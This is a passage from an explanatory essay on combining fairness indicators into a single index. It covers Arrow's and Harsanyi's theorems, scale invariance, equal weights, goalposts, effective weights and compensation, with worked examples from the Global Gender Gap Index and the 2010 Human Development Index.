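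3. A decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Divide it into two parts, P and Q, and use the rankings from the majority cycle: X, Y, Z for P, then Y, Z, X for Q, and Z, X, Y for any indicators outside the group. P and Q both rank Y above Z, so Y is above Z overall. If X is also above Z overall, P has prevailed against every other indicator and by step 2 is decisive. If X is not above Z, then Y must be above X, because Y is above Z and Z is at least level with X. Only Q ranks Y above X, so Q is decisive.

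4. Repeating step 3 eventually leaves a decisive group with one member, which is the dictator.

The argument depends on how little information the rule can use. To compare A with B, it can use only the fact that political voice favours A and the other three indicators favour B. It cannot use the sizes of the leads, which are 0.4 for A and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 for B.

Relaxing the ordering condition a little does not help much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if the rule must compare every pair but its ties need not be consistent with one another, there is an "oligarchy" of indicators. When every indicator in this group ranks one system above another, so does the rule. When even one of them does, the rule cannot rank the two systems the other way round. One example is the rule that treats two systems as tied unless one dominates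 the other. Its oligarchy includes every indicator, so they at least have equal power.

### Do Arrow's conditions fit indicators?

Philosophers of science have debated Arrow's conditions in a closely related case, the choice between scientific theories. Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists judge theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that there are many acceptable ways to weigh these against one another but no single correct one. Okasha points out that if the criteria are like voters and Arrow's conditions hold, no acceptable procedure exists.

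Morreau (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, defends Kuhn by rejecting universal domain for theories, because how simple a theory is depends on the theory itself, so many combinations of rankings could never arise. This reply is less convincing for fairness indicators. A country's poverty rate and its citizens' political voice can change in almost any combination, and the designer of an annual index has to choose the rule before seeing the figures. Cycles may be rare if the indicators are strongly correlated, but the designer cannot be sure of avoiding them.

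For combining indicators, the weakest part of Arrow's framework is its restriction to rankings. Arrow used only rankings because he thought utility is something in a person's mind, so it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. But most indicators are public figures with units, and an analyst who keeps only their order loses information.

### Which averages survive a change of scale?

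Sen showed in 1970 that rules meeting Arrow's other conditions become available once the inputs contain more information. How much information an indicator contains depends on which changes of scale preserve its meaning. On a ratio scale, such as weight, the unit can change but zero stays fixed, so a load that is twice as heavy as another in kilograms is also twice as heavy in pounds. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, zero can move too, so comparisons of differences remain true but statements that one temperature is twice another may not. On an ordinal scale, any change that preserves the order is allowed.

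Measuring each indicator more finely is not usually enough, because Arrow's result still holds if the analyst can compare differences within each indicator but cannot compare one indicator with another. In *Meaningful environmental indices*, Ebert and Welsch (2004) studied what different kinds of comparison make possible. They call an index meaningful if no permissible change of scale alters its ranking. The table combines their results, as Welsch reports them, with results from welfare economics.

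| What the analyst can compare | Permissible changes of scale | Rule that stays meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Only the order within each indicator | Any order-preserving change, separately for each indicator | One indicator dictates |
| Differences within each indicator | A separate unit and zero for each indicator | One indicator dictates |
| Levels across indicators | The same order-preserving change for all | Scoring by the lowest indicator |
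| Differences across indicators | A common unit, a separate zero for each | Arithmetic mean, with or without equal weights |
| Ratios within each indicator, all values positive | A separate unit for each, with zero fixed | Geometric mean, with or without equal weights |
| Levels and ratios across indicators | A common unit, with zero fixed | Any generalised mean, a family that includes the arithmetic and geometric means |

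The geometric mean needs no common unit. Welsch illustrates this with Dutch pollution figures for 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus, which over-fertilises soil and water, rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. A kiloton of phosphorus does about as much of this damage as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so an analyst could express the same loads as 3,060 and 3,100 kilotons of nitrogen.

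| Index | 1980 | 1985 | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, phosphorus units | 258 | 255 | Falls |
| Arithmetic mean, nitrogen units | 1,635 | 1,650 | Rises |
| Geometric mean, phosphorus units | 253.5 | 249.0 | Falls |
| Geometric mean, nitrogen units | 801.6 | 787.4 | Falls |

Switching to nitrogen multiplies one of the two indicators by ten. In the arithmetic mean, a change in that indicator then counts ten times as much, so the indicator's small rise now outweighs the fall in sulphur dioxide. In the geometric mean, the switch multiplies the index for both years by the square root of ten, so the ratio between the two years stays the same, and so does their ranking.

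Changing an indicator's unit does not alter a ranking based on the geometric mean, but moving its zero can, and the zero moves whenever someone changes the goalpost at the bottom of the indicator's scale. Some indices of water quality combine temperature with quantities of pollutants, and Welsch concludes that there is no meaningful way to do so because the zero of the temperature scale is a convention. A ranking's stability under a change of units also does not show that the ranking is just or that it weighs the indicators correctly.

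### Where comparability comes from

The exchange rate between nitrogen and phosphorus comes from science, but no experiment can show how much schooling makes up for a given loss of political voice. The exchange rate between fairness indicators therefore has to come from a judgment about justice.

Many fairness indicators are percentages, such as the poverty rate or the share of adults who vote, and nobody can change their units as they can change kilograms to pounds. Okasha observes that when the numbers are fixed in this way, comparisons between criteria automatically become meaningful, though only in a technical sense. An analyst can average the two percentages without the risk that a change of unit will reverse the result, but ten points of poverty may still matter far more than ten points of turnout.

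Another proposal replaces numbers with grades. *Social choice theory* has a version for elections, in which voters grade candidates instead of ranking them. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* adapts the idea to Kuhn's problem of theory choice. Each theory receives a verdict on each criterion, and a scoring function turns the verdicts into a total. The resulting rule satisfies Arrow's conditions. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, considers grades that have only an order. Grading depends on a shared standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main challenge in elections is to ensure that an A means the same to every voter. In a fairness measure, "poor" on political voice would have to be as serious as "poor" on material security, and deciding whether it is again requires a judgment about justice.

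Once the analyst has made such judgments, many rules satisfy Arrow's conditions. Okasha concludes that escaping Arrow's problem brings back Kuhn's problem of having too many acceptable rules and no agreed way to choose between them. Some fields have a further argument for a particular rule. Supporters of Bayesian reasoning, for example, rank hypotheses by multiplying how plausible each was beforehand by how probable it makes the evidence, and they derive this rule from probability theory. Fairness has no equally accepted theory from which to derive a rule for combining indicators.

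Patty and Penn (2015), in *Analyzing Big Data*, argue that different formulas measure different things. For example, they compare three indices of how central a family was in the network of marriages among 15 leading families in early fifteenth-century Florence: the number of families it had married into, how often it lay on the shortest path between two others, and how close it was to all the rest. The Medici come first on all three. The Strozzi tie for second on the number of marriages but are seventh on shortest paths. Patty and Penn also construct three other networks in which every family has the same number of marriages as in the real one, but a family other than the Medici is most central by the other two indices, so someone who only counts marriages cannot tell these networks apart.

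Every index loses information in this way, as the unweighted average loses the difference between B and C. If the choice of formula remains open, Welsch suggests calculating a range of indices and reporting how many show an improvement. This applies the intersection approach to formulas. Agreement across a wide range of indices is fairly convincing, while disagreement shows that the ranking depends on the formula.

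### An argument for weighted sums

Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues for a single way of combining indicators, the weighted sum. He considers how to evaluate algorithms such as COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, by several measures of fairness and accuracy at once, but his argument applies equally to other sets of indicators. It relies on a theorem about combining people's preferences that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

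Kinney imagines one evaluator for each indicator, who cares about nothing else. Each evaluator has a utility function, u, which rises with the indicator and represents how good each value is in that evaluator's eyes. Kinney then considers lotteries, in which chance determines the values of the indicators. The evaluators judge a lottery by its expected utility, the average of the utilities it might produce weighted by their probabilities, and the overall evaluation uses expected values too. His main condition is that if every evaluator is indifferent between two lotteries, the overall evaluation must be indifferent as well. The overall value V must then have the form

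V = a + w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ)

where a is a constant and the ws are weights.

A small example shows why the condition is so powerful. Suppose there are two indicators, and each can have a utility of 0 or 1. One lottery gives an even chance of (1, 1) and (0, 0), while the other gives an even chance of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both evaluators have a 50 per cent chance of 1 in either lottery, so both are indifferent. Overall indifference then requires

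V(1, 1) + V(0, 0) = V(1, 0) + V(0, 1)

which is the same as

V(1, 1) − V(0, 1) = V(1, 0) − V(0, 0)

An improvement in the first indicator must therefore add the same amount whether the second is high or low. Scoring by the lowest indicator violates this, because V(1, 1) is 1 and the other three values are 0.

Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have criticised conditions of this kind, arguing that what matters is how things turn out and that people's agreement beforehand may hide a bad outcome. Given a choice between a certain (0.5, 0.5) and an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1), each evaluator expects 0.5 either way and is indifferent. But the gamble is certain to leave one of them with nothing, which looks like a good reason to prefer the sure outcome.

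Kinney accepts that this objection is strong when the utilities represent the well-being of real people, because a gain to one person does not cancel a wrong to another. But his evaluators are imaginary, so nobody is wronged when one of them does badly. He thinks a real person who cared about only one measure would be "viciously myopic".

This seems right as far as it goes, but it weakens the case for Kinney's condition. He defends it as a minimal form of equal consideration for all the evaluators' interests, and it is unclear why anyone owes equal consideration to imaginary people. Low values can also represent harm to real people. B's 0.2 for political voice describes the situation of actual citizens, and a critic could reasonably refuse to gamble with their interests.

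Kinney also acknowledges that a different condition, weak Pareto for lotteries, need not lead to a weighted sum, as the economist John Weymark showed. It requires only that if every evaluator strictly prefers one lottery to another, the overall evaluation must rank it higher too. But scoring by the lowest indicator violates this condition as well. Both evaluators prefer the same gamble to a certain (0.4, 0.4), since 0.5 is more than 0.4, yet the rule gives the gamble 0 and the sure outcome 0.4. If some lottery is better than another for every evaluator and the overall evaluation uses expected values, weak Pareto implies a weighted sum. Someone who wants to score systems by their lowest indicator has to reject one of these assumptions, perhaps for the reason Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve give.

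### What the theorem leaves open

Kinney's result allows one indicator to determine the whole measure, since a weight of 1 for political voice and 0 for the other indicators satisfies his condition. He deliberately leaves the weights open, and thinks that people should choose them by deliberation because the weights express moral and political values. He also warns that an indicator with a wide range of values can dominate the others unless the weights correct for it. V is mainly useful for comparing alternatives under the same weights and utility functions, and its value for a single algorithm means little by itself.

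The theorem also allows more interaction between indicators than the formula suggests. Kinney notes that it still holds if some of the utility functions depend on several indicators. An analyst could therefore add an evaluator who cares only about whichever indicator is lowest, and give that evaluator a large weight. With such evaluators, almost any formula can count as a weighted sum. The theorem rules out much more if each utility function depends on a single indicator, but a critic who cares about balance has no reason to accept that restriction.

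Even then, a weighted sum of utilities need not be a weighted average of the indicators. The utility functions may be curved, so an improvement counts for more when the indicator is low. If every utility is the logarithm of its indicator and the weights are equal, the sum ranks systems in the same order as the geometric mean. B and C no longer tie, because the product of B's four values is 0.1296 and the product of C's is 0.1728. Kinney's argument is compatible with both an unweighted average and a geometric mean, and the choice between them depends on the shape of the utility functions.

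A similar choice arises in applying Harsanyi's theorem to people. Harsanyi took it to support utilitarianism, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* explains that this requires extra premises. One of them is that a risky prospect is as good for a person as the average well-being it offers. If that premise instead uses the average of a function of well-being that gives more weight to gains at low levels, the same reasoning supports prioritarianism.

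## Does an unweighted average really treat all indicators alike?

Neither Arrow's theorem nor Harsanyi's determines how much each indicator should count. Many index builders respond by giving every indicator the same weight. This is the norm in indices of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, according to *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe’s Sustainable Development Goal performance*. In an unweighted average, a gain of 0.1 on any normalised indicator offsets a loss of 0.1 on any other. The average treats the indicators alike in that respect, but some may still largely determine the ranking while others hardly affect it.

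### The case for equal weights

One argument for equal weights is that if nobody has a reason to count political voice for more than education, or the reverse, a larger weight for either would be arbitrary. This can be made precise for weighted averages if an analyst does not know the right weights and her uncertainty is symmetric, meaning that she would find any set of weights just as plausible if two indicators swapped weights. Each of n indicators then has an expected weight of 1/n. Because the score is a sum of weights multiplied by values, its expected value is the unweighted average.

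The argument doesn't apply to someone who has a reason to rank the indicators, as Rawls thought he had for liberty. It also takes the list of indicators for granted. The principle of indifference in probability theory, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities we have no reason to distinguish, has a similar problem, because its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. In the example of the three systems, B and C tie at 0.70. Suppose the builder splits access to education into schools and universities, and each system keeps its original value on both parts. B's average becomes 0.74 and C's 0.72. If the builder instead splits political voice into voting and free speech in the same way, B's average is 0.60 and C's is again 0.72. The choice of which indicator to split therefore changes which system ranks higher, even though every indicator has a weight of one fifth in both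 versions.

Equal weights are also easy to understand and check, and they make an index harder to manipulate. A government that has committed itself to equal weights cannot quietly reduce the weight of an indicator on which it does badly, though whoever builds the index can still split one indicator or drop another. The European assessment gives a related reason, that unequal weights risk subjective bias. Its other reason, that unequal weights would contradict the "indivisible nature" of the goals, is less convincing. Goals can be inseparable without being equally important, and an average that lets success on one goal make up for failure on another hardly treats them as indivisible.

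The statistical argument for equal weights comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he compared them with weights fitted to data by regression. He called equal weights improper because they are not chosen to fit the data. Predictions of graduate students' grades made with equal weights had a correlation of 0.60 with the actual grades, while regression weights reached 0.57 on students outside the sample used to fit them. For teachers' later ratings of students, the figures were 0.48 and 0.38. Equal weights did worse at telling neurotic from psychotic patients by their answers to a personality test, with a correlation of 0.34 compared with 0.46 for regression weights. Equal weights often do well because fitted weights reflect chance patterns in a small sample, and because different sets of positive weights give similar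 scores when the predictors are positively correlated.

Dawes's result requires that someone has already chosen relevant predictors and knows whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. He also put the predictors on scales with equal spread before adding them up. Most importantly, he could compare the predictions with an outcome, such as students' later grades, but no such outcome exists for fairness. His work gives some reason to think that the exact weights will matter little if the indicators are strongly correlated, but it cannot show that equal weights are right.

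### How goalposts set the exchange rate

Equal weights apply to indicators after normalisation. In the original units, one more unit of an indicator adds its weight divided by the distance between its goalposts:

effect of one unit = w / (value set to 1 − value set to 0)

Changing the minimum and maximum values used to rescale an indicator therefore changes the trade-off between indicators, even if each keeps a weight of one half. Suppose two countries, P and Q, are each measured by a schooling score from 0 to 100 and by life expectancy in years.

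| Country | Schooling score | Life expectancy | Average with goalposts of 70 and 80 years | Average with goalposts of 20 and 85 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 74 | (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45 | (0.50 + 0.83) / 2 = 0.67 |
| Q | 60 | 72 | (0.60 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.40 | (0.60 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.70 |

P's lead of two years equals 0.20 on the normalised scale if the goalposts are ten years apart, but only 0.03 if they are 65 years apart. Q's lead in schooling is 0.10 either way, so the two countries would tie if the goalposts were exactly 20 years apart. As long as both countries lie between the goalposts, their ranking depends only on how far apart the goalposts are.

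Equal weights mean that moving from the lower goalpost to the upper one counts equally on every indicator. If the goalposts for life expectancy are 70 and 80, ten extra years of life count as much as raising schooling from zero to the maximum. If they are 20 and 85, it takes 65 extra years to match that. Decision analysts call setting weights by comparing such ranges "swing weighting". Someone who finds neither comparison plausible has a reason to change the goalposts or the weights, since either change can adjust how much a year of life counts relative to schooling.

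Many builders take the lowest and highest values in their data as the goalposts. If life expectancies in an index range from 70 to 80, this method puts P ahead. If a country with a life expectancy of 55 then joins, the goalposts are 25 years apart, and P gets 0.63 and Q gets 0.64. Neither country has changed, but their order has reversed, much as D's political voice affected the order of B and C under the Borda count. Fixed goalposts prevent this, and Da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend either these or a single set calculated from all years together for comparisons over time.

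### Dimensions with many indicators and few

The European assessment uses 166 indicators, of which 57 are about the environment, so equal weights give the environment 34 per cent of the total. That share depends on how many suitable statistics the researchers found, not on a judgment about the environment's importance. Subjects that are easy to measure may have many more indicators than subjects that are hard to measure.

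*Developing the multi-dimensional mobility divide index (MDI)*, a paper on a measure of access to public transport, rules out equal weighting for this reason. That goes too far, because a builder can average the indicators within each dimension first and then average the dimensions. Each dimension then has the same stated weight, but an indicator has less weight in a dimension with more indicators. The builder therefore has to decide whether to weight indicators or dimensions equally.

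The result then depends on how the builder groups the indicators. Suppose equal treatment in court and political voice form one dimension, civic rights, while material security and education are separate dimensions. Each civic indicator gets a weight of 1/6 and each of the others gets 1/3, so B scores 0.77 and C scores 0.65. If material security and education instead form a single social dimension and the civic indicators are separate, B scores 0.63 and C scores 0.75. Both groupings look natural, and both give all dimensions equal weight.

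### Spread and correlation

Even with suitable goalposts and dimensions, some indicators can affect the ranking more than others. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a dean who scores faculty members by the unweighted average of their publications, teaching and administrative work. Suppose the three are unrelated, but publications have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean, a measure of spread) of 7 and the other two have variances of 1. Publications account for 7/9 of the variance in the combined score, and teaching and administration for 1/9 each. The article gives 1/63 for each of these two, but its own formula gives 1/9. The combined ranking mostly follows publications because staff differ much more in how much they publish than in teaching or administration.

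The dean can standardise the indicators by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. All three then have a variance of 1, but correlation can still make their influence on the combined score unequal. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, a person who does well on one of the two tends to do well on the other, so both tend to move the score in the same direction. The squared correlation with the combined score is 0.66 for both teaching and administration, but 0.23 for publications. A researcher might reasonably complain that teaching now matters almost three times as much as research.

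In the extreme case, the two correlated indicators are identical, and the unweighted average of three indicators is really an average of two, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. This double counting is a mistake if both indicators measure the same thing, as when two surveys ask the same people the same question. But if they measure separate parts of fairness that happen to go together, as trial rights and voting rights may, there is reason to count each. The correlation coefficient can be the same in both cases, so whoever builds the measure has to look at what the indicators mean.

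Differences in spread between indicators are not always a fault. If every country in an index gave all adults the vote, an indicator of voting rights would not affect the ranking, whatever its weight. The index would still take voting rights into account, because a country that abolished elections would lose points.

### Measuring effective weights

Psychologists who worked on test scores in the 1960s were the first to define an effective weight. Writing y for the combined score and V for variance, they used

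eᵢ = cov(wᵢxᵢ, y) / V(y)

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. Because the terms wᵢxᵢ add up to y, the effective weights add up to 1. For the dean's correlated indicators they are 0.23 for publications and 0.39 each for teaching and administration. They can be negative, and they reflect only straight-line relationships, so Paruolo and colleagues prefer a measure that the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

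Sᵢ = V(E(y | xᵢ)) / V(y)

Here E(y | xᵢ) is the average combined score among countries with a given value of indicator i. To estimate it, an analyst plots the combined scores against the indicator and fits a smooth curve through the points. Sᵢ is the variance of the curve's heights divided by the variance of the scores. It is the share of the variance in scores that would disappear, on average, if the indicator were the same everywhere. If the curve is a straight line, Sᵢ is the squared correlation between the indicator and the combined score.

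In the dean's example, teaching has 1.7 times as much influence as publications by the psychologists' measure and 2.9 times as much by Pearson's. The order is the same, but whether one indicator counts for "three times as much" as another depends on the measure.

### What researchers found in published indices

Paruolo and colleagues applied Pearson's measure to six published indices. In the 2010 edition of the HDI, the health, education and income dimensions had equal weights and similar influence, with S values of 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90. This balance was partly luck, because it depended on the three dimensions having similar variances and correlations. The stated weights in the 2009 edition ranged from 0.11 for school enrolment to 0.33 for income and life expectancy, yet all four indicators had S values between 0.78 and 0.84. They were so closely correlated that the unequal weights made little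 difference to their influence.

The Index of African Governance weights its five dimensions equally. The rule of law, which includes transparency and corruption, had an S of 0.76, while the other four ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. The Sustainable Society Index was much less balanced. Its dimensions for a country's use of resources and for the country's effect on the world's sustainability each have a stated weight of 2/7. Holding resource use constant would remove about two thirds of the variance in scores, while holding the effect on the world's sustainability constant would remove less than a tenth. Countries that do well on some of the index's dimensions tend to do badly on others, so the effects partly cancel out.

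Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, studied the Good Country Index, which ranks 125 countries by what they contribute to the rest of humanity. Its seven components each have a weight of 1/7, or 0.143. To compare the components' influences with their weights, Becker and colleagues divided each S by the sum of all seven S values.

| Component | Stated weight | Share of influence |
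|---|---|---|
| Culture | 0.143 | 0.235 |
| World order | 0.143 | 0.235 |
| Science, technology and knowledge | 0.143 | 0.187 |
| Planet and climate | 0.143 | 0.122 |
| Health and wellbeing | 0.143 | 0.115 |
| Prosperity and equality | 0.143 | 0.090 |
| International peace and security | 0.143 | 0.017 |

The main cause of this is correlation between the components. Culture has a correlation of 0.78 with science and 0.65 with world order, while peace and security is negatively correlated with the other six. Differences in spread cannot explain much, because the index averages each country's rank on the seven components, and ranks from 1 to 125 have the same variance for every component unless there are many ties.

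Becker and colleagues also split each component's influence into two parts. They predict the component from the other six and measure how much of the combined score is explained by the part the others fail to predict. The rest of the influence comes from the component's correlation with the others. If that part is large, changing the component's weight will have little effect on the ranking.

An indicator can have influence in this statistical sense while adding little to the score. When Becker and colleagues searched for positive weights that would bring the seven influences closer together, culture and world order ended up with weights at or near zero. Their shares of influence were still 0.159 and 0.163, because countries that did well on the other components also tended to do well on these two. Under these weights, a country that improved only its culture would have gained almost nothing.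 Pearson's measure therefore helps to show which indicators the ranking resembles, but how much a reform would raise a country's score depends on the weights and goalposts.

### The Global Gender Gap Index

The Global Gender Gap Index adjusts for differences in spread among its indicators but not among its dimensions. The World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) lists four dimensions, or "subindexes": economic participation and opportunity, educational attainment, health and survival, and political empowerment. For the 97 economies in the index since 2006, the overall score rose from 64.2 per cent that year to 69.4 per cent in 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Gender Parity Still 120 Years Away* (2026).

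Each indicator in the World Economic Forum's Global Gender Gap Index starts as a ratio, such as the number of women in parliament divided by the number of men, where 1 means parity and 0 means complete inequality. Some ratios vary far more between countries than others, and the *Global Gender Gap Report 2023* (2023) explains that a plain average would implicitly give more weight to the indicator with the largest standard deviation. Within each subindex, the Forum therefore divides 0.01 by each indicator's standard deviation and weights the indicators in proportion to the results. *Benchmarking gender gaps, 2025* (2025) describes the index as still using the methodology of 2006.

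Suppose a subindex has two indicators with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.20. Dividing 0.01 by each gives 0.20 and 0.05, which become weights of 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to sum to 1. A country that improves by one standard deviation on either indicator then gains 0.04 on the subindex. The stated weights are very unequal, and the Forum chooses them to make the indicators' influence more equal.

The Forum then takes the simple average of the four subindexes. They contain 14 indicators: five for the economy, four for education, two for health and three for politics. If all 14 had equal weights, the economy would get 36 per cent of the total and health 14 per cent. Instead each subindex gets 25 per cent, so a health indicator has an average weight of 12.5 per cent and an economic one 5 per cent.

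The index does not adjust for spread at this level, although the spread of scores differs greatly between subindexes. Nearly all countries score between about 0.93 and 0.98 on health, while scores on political empowerment run from close to 0 to above 0.9. Going from the bottom to the top of the range on health adds little more than 0.01 to a country's overall score, whereas doing the same on political empowerment adds more than 0.2. So even though each subindex has a weight of a quarter, political empowerment affects the ranking far more than health does.

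The Forum's reason for adjusting the indicators seems to apply to the subindexes too. One could reply that countries differ more in politics than in health, and that an adjustment would make a gap of one percentage point in health count as much as a gap of many points in politics. But this reply is also a reason to doubt the adjustment within subindexes. The sex ratio at birth receives more than two thirds of the weight in the health subindex because it varies very little between countries. That weight may be right, since even a small shortage of girls can mean that many parents are aborting female fetuses. If so, the seriousness of the practice justifies the weight, and a small standard deviation is only a rough guide to seriousness.

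### Remedies and their costs

The best protection against arbitrary goalposts is to choose them for a reason that people can debate, such as the level at which a good becomes adequate, and to keep them fixed. Choosing them this way requires a judgment about justice for every indicator, so a builder cannot avoid such judgments by adopting equal weights. The builder can also recalculate the ranking with other reasonable goalposts and report which positions change.

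Standardising removes differences in spread, but Paruolo and colleagues describe its drawbacks. It works poorly if a few countries have extreme values. If the builder recalculates the means and standard deviations each year, scores from different years are no longer comparable. Keeping the old figures preserves comparability, but they become outdated. If countries converged on education, for example, weights based on the original spread would no longer give education the same influence as the other indicators.

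An index builder can avoid double counting by merging indicators that measure the same thing, or by averaging them first so that they share one weight. This is easy and usually sensible, but it requires an argument that the indicators do measure the same thing. Merging separate parts of fairness because they are correlated would hide the cases where they differ. Trial rights and voting rights may go together in most countries, but an index needs both to describe the countries that protect one and not the other.

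A more ambitious remedy is to adjust the stated weights until the indicators have equal influence. This can succeed if the indicators are only weakly correlated. Becker and colleagues did this for an index of how well land retains water, whose five indicators had equal weights of 0.20 but shares of influence from 0.096 to 0.313. Weights between 0.10 and 0.29 brought every share to 0.20. For the Good Country Index, equal influence would require negative weights for culture and for peace and security, so a country could improve its score by doing more harm to international peace. The weights found in the search also changed the ranking drastically, with Sudan rising by 86 places and Ireland falling from first to 21st. Paruolo and colleagues likewise found that no set of positive weights would give the five dimensions of the Index of African Governance equal influence, at least if the relationships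 are assumed to be linear.

Becker and colleagues do not recommend applying such weights blindly, and use them mainly to detect problems. This seems right, because an index that rewards harm to peace is worse than one in which peace has little influence on the ranking. If dimensions are strongly negatively correlated, Paruolo and colleagues suggest leaving them uncombined. Readers could then see that a country does well on culture and badly on peace, but they would have no overall ranking. A builder who wants to keep the ranking can at least publish each indicator's influence next to its stated weight, so that readers don't mistake a weight of 1/7 for a seventh of the influence.

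## Should a high score on one indicator make up for a low score on another?

Even with sensible goalposts and uncorrelated indicators, an unweighted average can hide a failure. Suppose B's rulers abolish elections and censor the press, so that political voice falls from 0.2 to 0, while material security and education rise from 0.9 to 1. B's average is still 0.70. Gains in political voice could make up for a loss of prosperity in the same way, so the average does not favour prosperity over political voice.

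Compensation is the degree to which a high value on one indicator can make up for a low value on another. A symmetric rule, which favours no indicator, can allow full, partial or no compensation, so a builder who chooses one must still decide how much to allow.

### A family of averages

The generalised mean has a single parameter, p, that sets the degree of compensation. With equal weights, its formula is

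Mₚ = [(x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Each indicator is raised to the power p, the results are averaged, and the last step undoes the power. If p is 1, this is the unweighted average, or arithmetic mean. If p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. The formula breaks down at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest indicator. (Values of p above 1 reward imbalance, so they are of little use here.)

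| Rule | p | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | B and C tie, then A |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | C, then A and B tie |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.58 | A, C, B |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | A, C, B |

All four rules are symmetric, but A ranks last under the first rule and first under the last two. A's score is the same under every rule because its four indicators are equal. A ties with B at p = 0 and scores higher than C when p is below about −0.66.

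The rate of substitution shows how this happens. It is the amount by which indicator k must rise, per unit, to make up for a very small loss on indicator j. For the generalised mean, da Silva Vieira and colleagues give it as

rate = (wⱼ / wₖ) × (xₖ / xⱼ)^(1 − p)

With equal weights, the first factor is 1. In B, material security is 4.5 times as high as political voice. Offsetting a small loss of political voice therefore takes a gain in material security that is equal to the loss if p is 1, 4.5 times as large if p is 0, and about 20 times as large if p is −1. Under the minimum, no gain in material security is enough. For any p below 1, the rate rises as the low indicator falls, which is how da Silva Vieira and colleagues define limited substitutability. They call the arithmetic mean fully compensatory, the geometric and harmonic means partially compensatory, and the minimum non-compensatory.

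Because no indicator can exceed 1, B could also let political voice fall only so far without lowering its overall score. If the other three indicators were all 1, political voice could fall to 0.13 under the geometric mean and 0.18 under the harmonic mean, but under the minimum it could not fall at all.

### The Human Development Index in 2010

Until 2010, UNDP's Human Development Index was the arithmetic mean of its values for health, education and income. The economist Meghnad Desai objected in 1991 that adding the three treated them as perfect substitutes, as Anand recounts in *Recasting Human Development Measures* (2018). UNDP switched to the geometric mean in its 2010 report, explaining that the three dimensions would no longer be perfect substitutes and that the new method captured "how well rounded a country's performance is".

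In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the UNDP office that produces the index, gave the example of a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic, which should put more emphasis on improving health than before. But under an arithmetic mean, a given improvement in health adds the same amount to the index no matter how bad health has become.

The new formula hardly changed the ranking of countries, with a rank correlation of 0.999 between the two versions. But the World Bank economist Martin Ravallion pointed out that it greatly changed how much income makes up for a shorter life. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011) calculates the extra annual income per person that would offset a one-year fall in life expectancy and keep a country's index unchanged. The amount was $0.51 for Zimbabwe and about $9,000 for the richest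 countries.

The figure follows from the formula. If Y is income per person, L is life expectancy, and Y₀ and L₀ are their lower goalposts, the geometric mean values a year of life at

Y × ln(Y / Y₀) / (L − L₀)

Zimbabwe's income was $176. UNDP had set the lower goalpost for income at $163, which was Zimbabwe's income in 2008, so the logarithm of the ratio of the two is only 0.077. With a life expectancy of about 47 years and a lower goalpost of 20, an extra year of life is worth about 50 cents in the index. With the same goalposts, an arithmetic mean would have put the value at about $18.

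Rodríguez replied that the index measures capabilities, not welfare. In his view, the dollar value of a year of life differs so much between rich and poor countries because extra income adds very little to what people in rich countries can do and be. This explains only part of the gap. The index already takes the logarithm of income to allow for its declining contribution. With an arithmetic mean, that would make a year of life worth the same fraction of income everywhere, so its dollar value would be 460 times as high in the richest country as in the poorest, matching the gap in income. Under the geometric mean, Ravallion found a gap of more than 17,000 times. Most of the difference between the two figures arises because Zimbabwe's income was so close to the lower goalpost.

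In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion accused Rodríguez of inconsistency. Rodríguez had called it incorrect to calculate the index's trade-offs, but he defended the new formula because it limited substitution, which is a claim about trade-offs. Ravallion agreed that the old formula was flawed, but he preferred an index devised by Satya Chakravarty, which averages a concave function of each dimension, such as its square root. With that index, a low income doesn't reduce what an extra year of life adds to the score. An average of square roots ranks countries the same way as the generalised mean with p = 0.5, so this version allows more compensation than the geometric mean. Rodríguez objected that Ravallion had also dropped the special treatment of income without giving an ethical reason.

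*The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but that the HDI produces more sensible rankings. The value the HDI places on education is also oddly high. Ravallion reports in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) that the new formula values extra schooling at many times its economic return.

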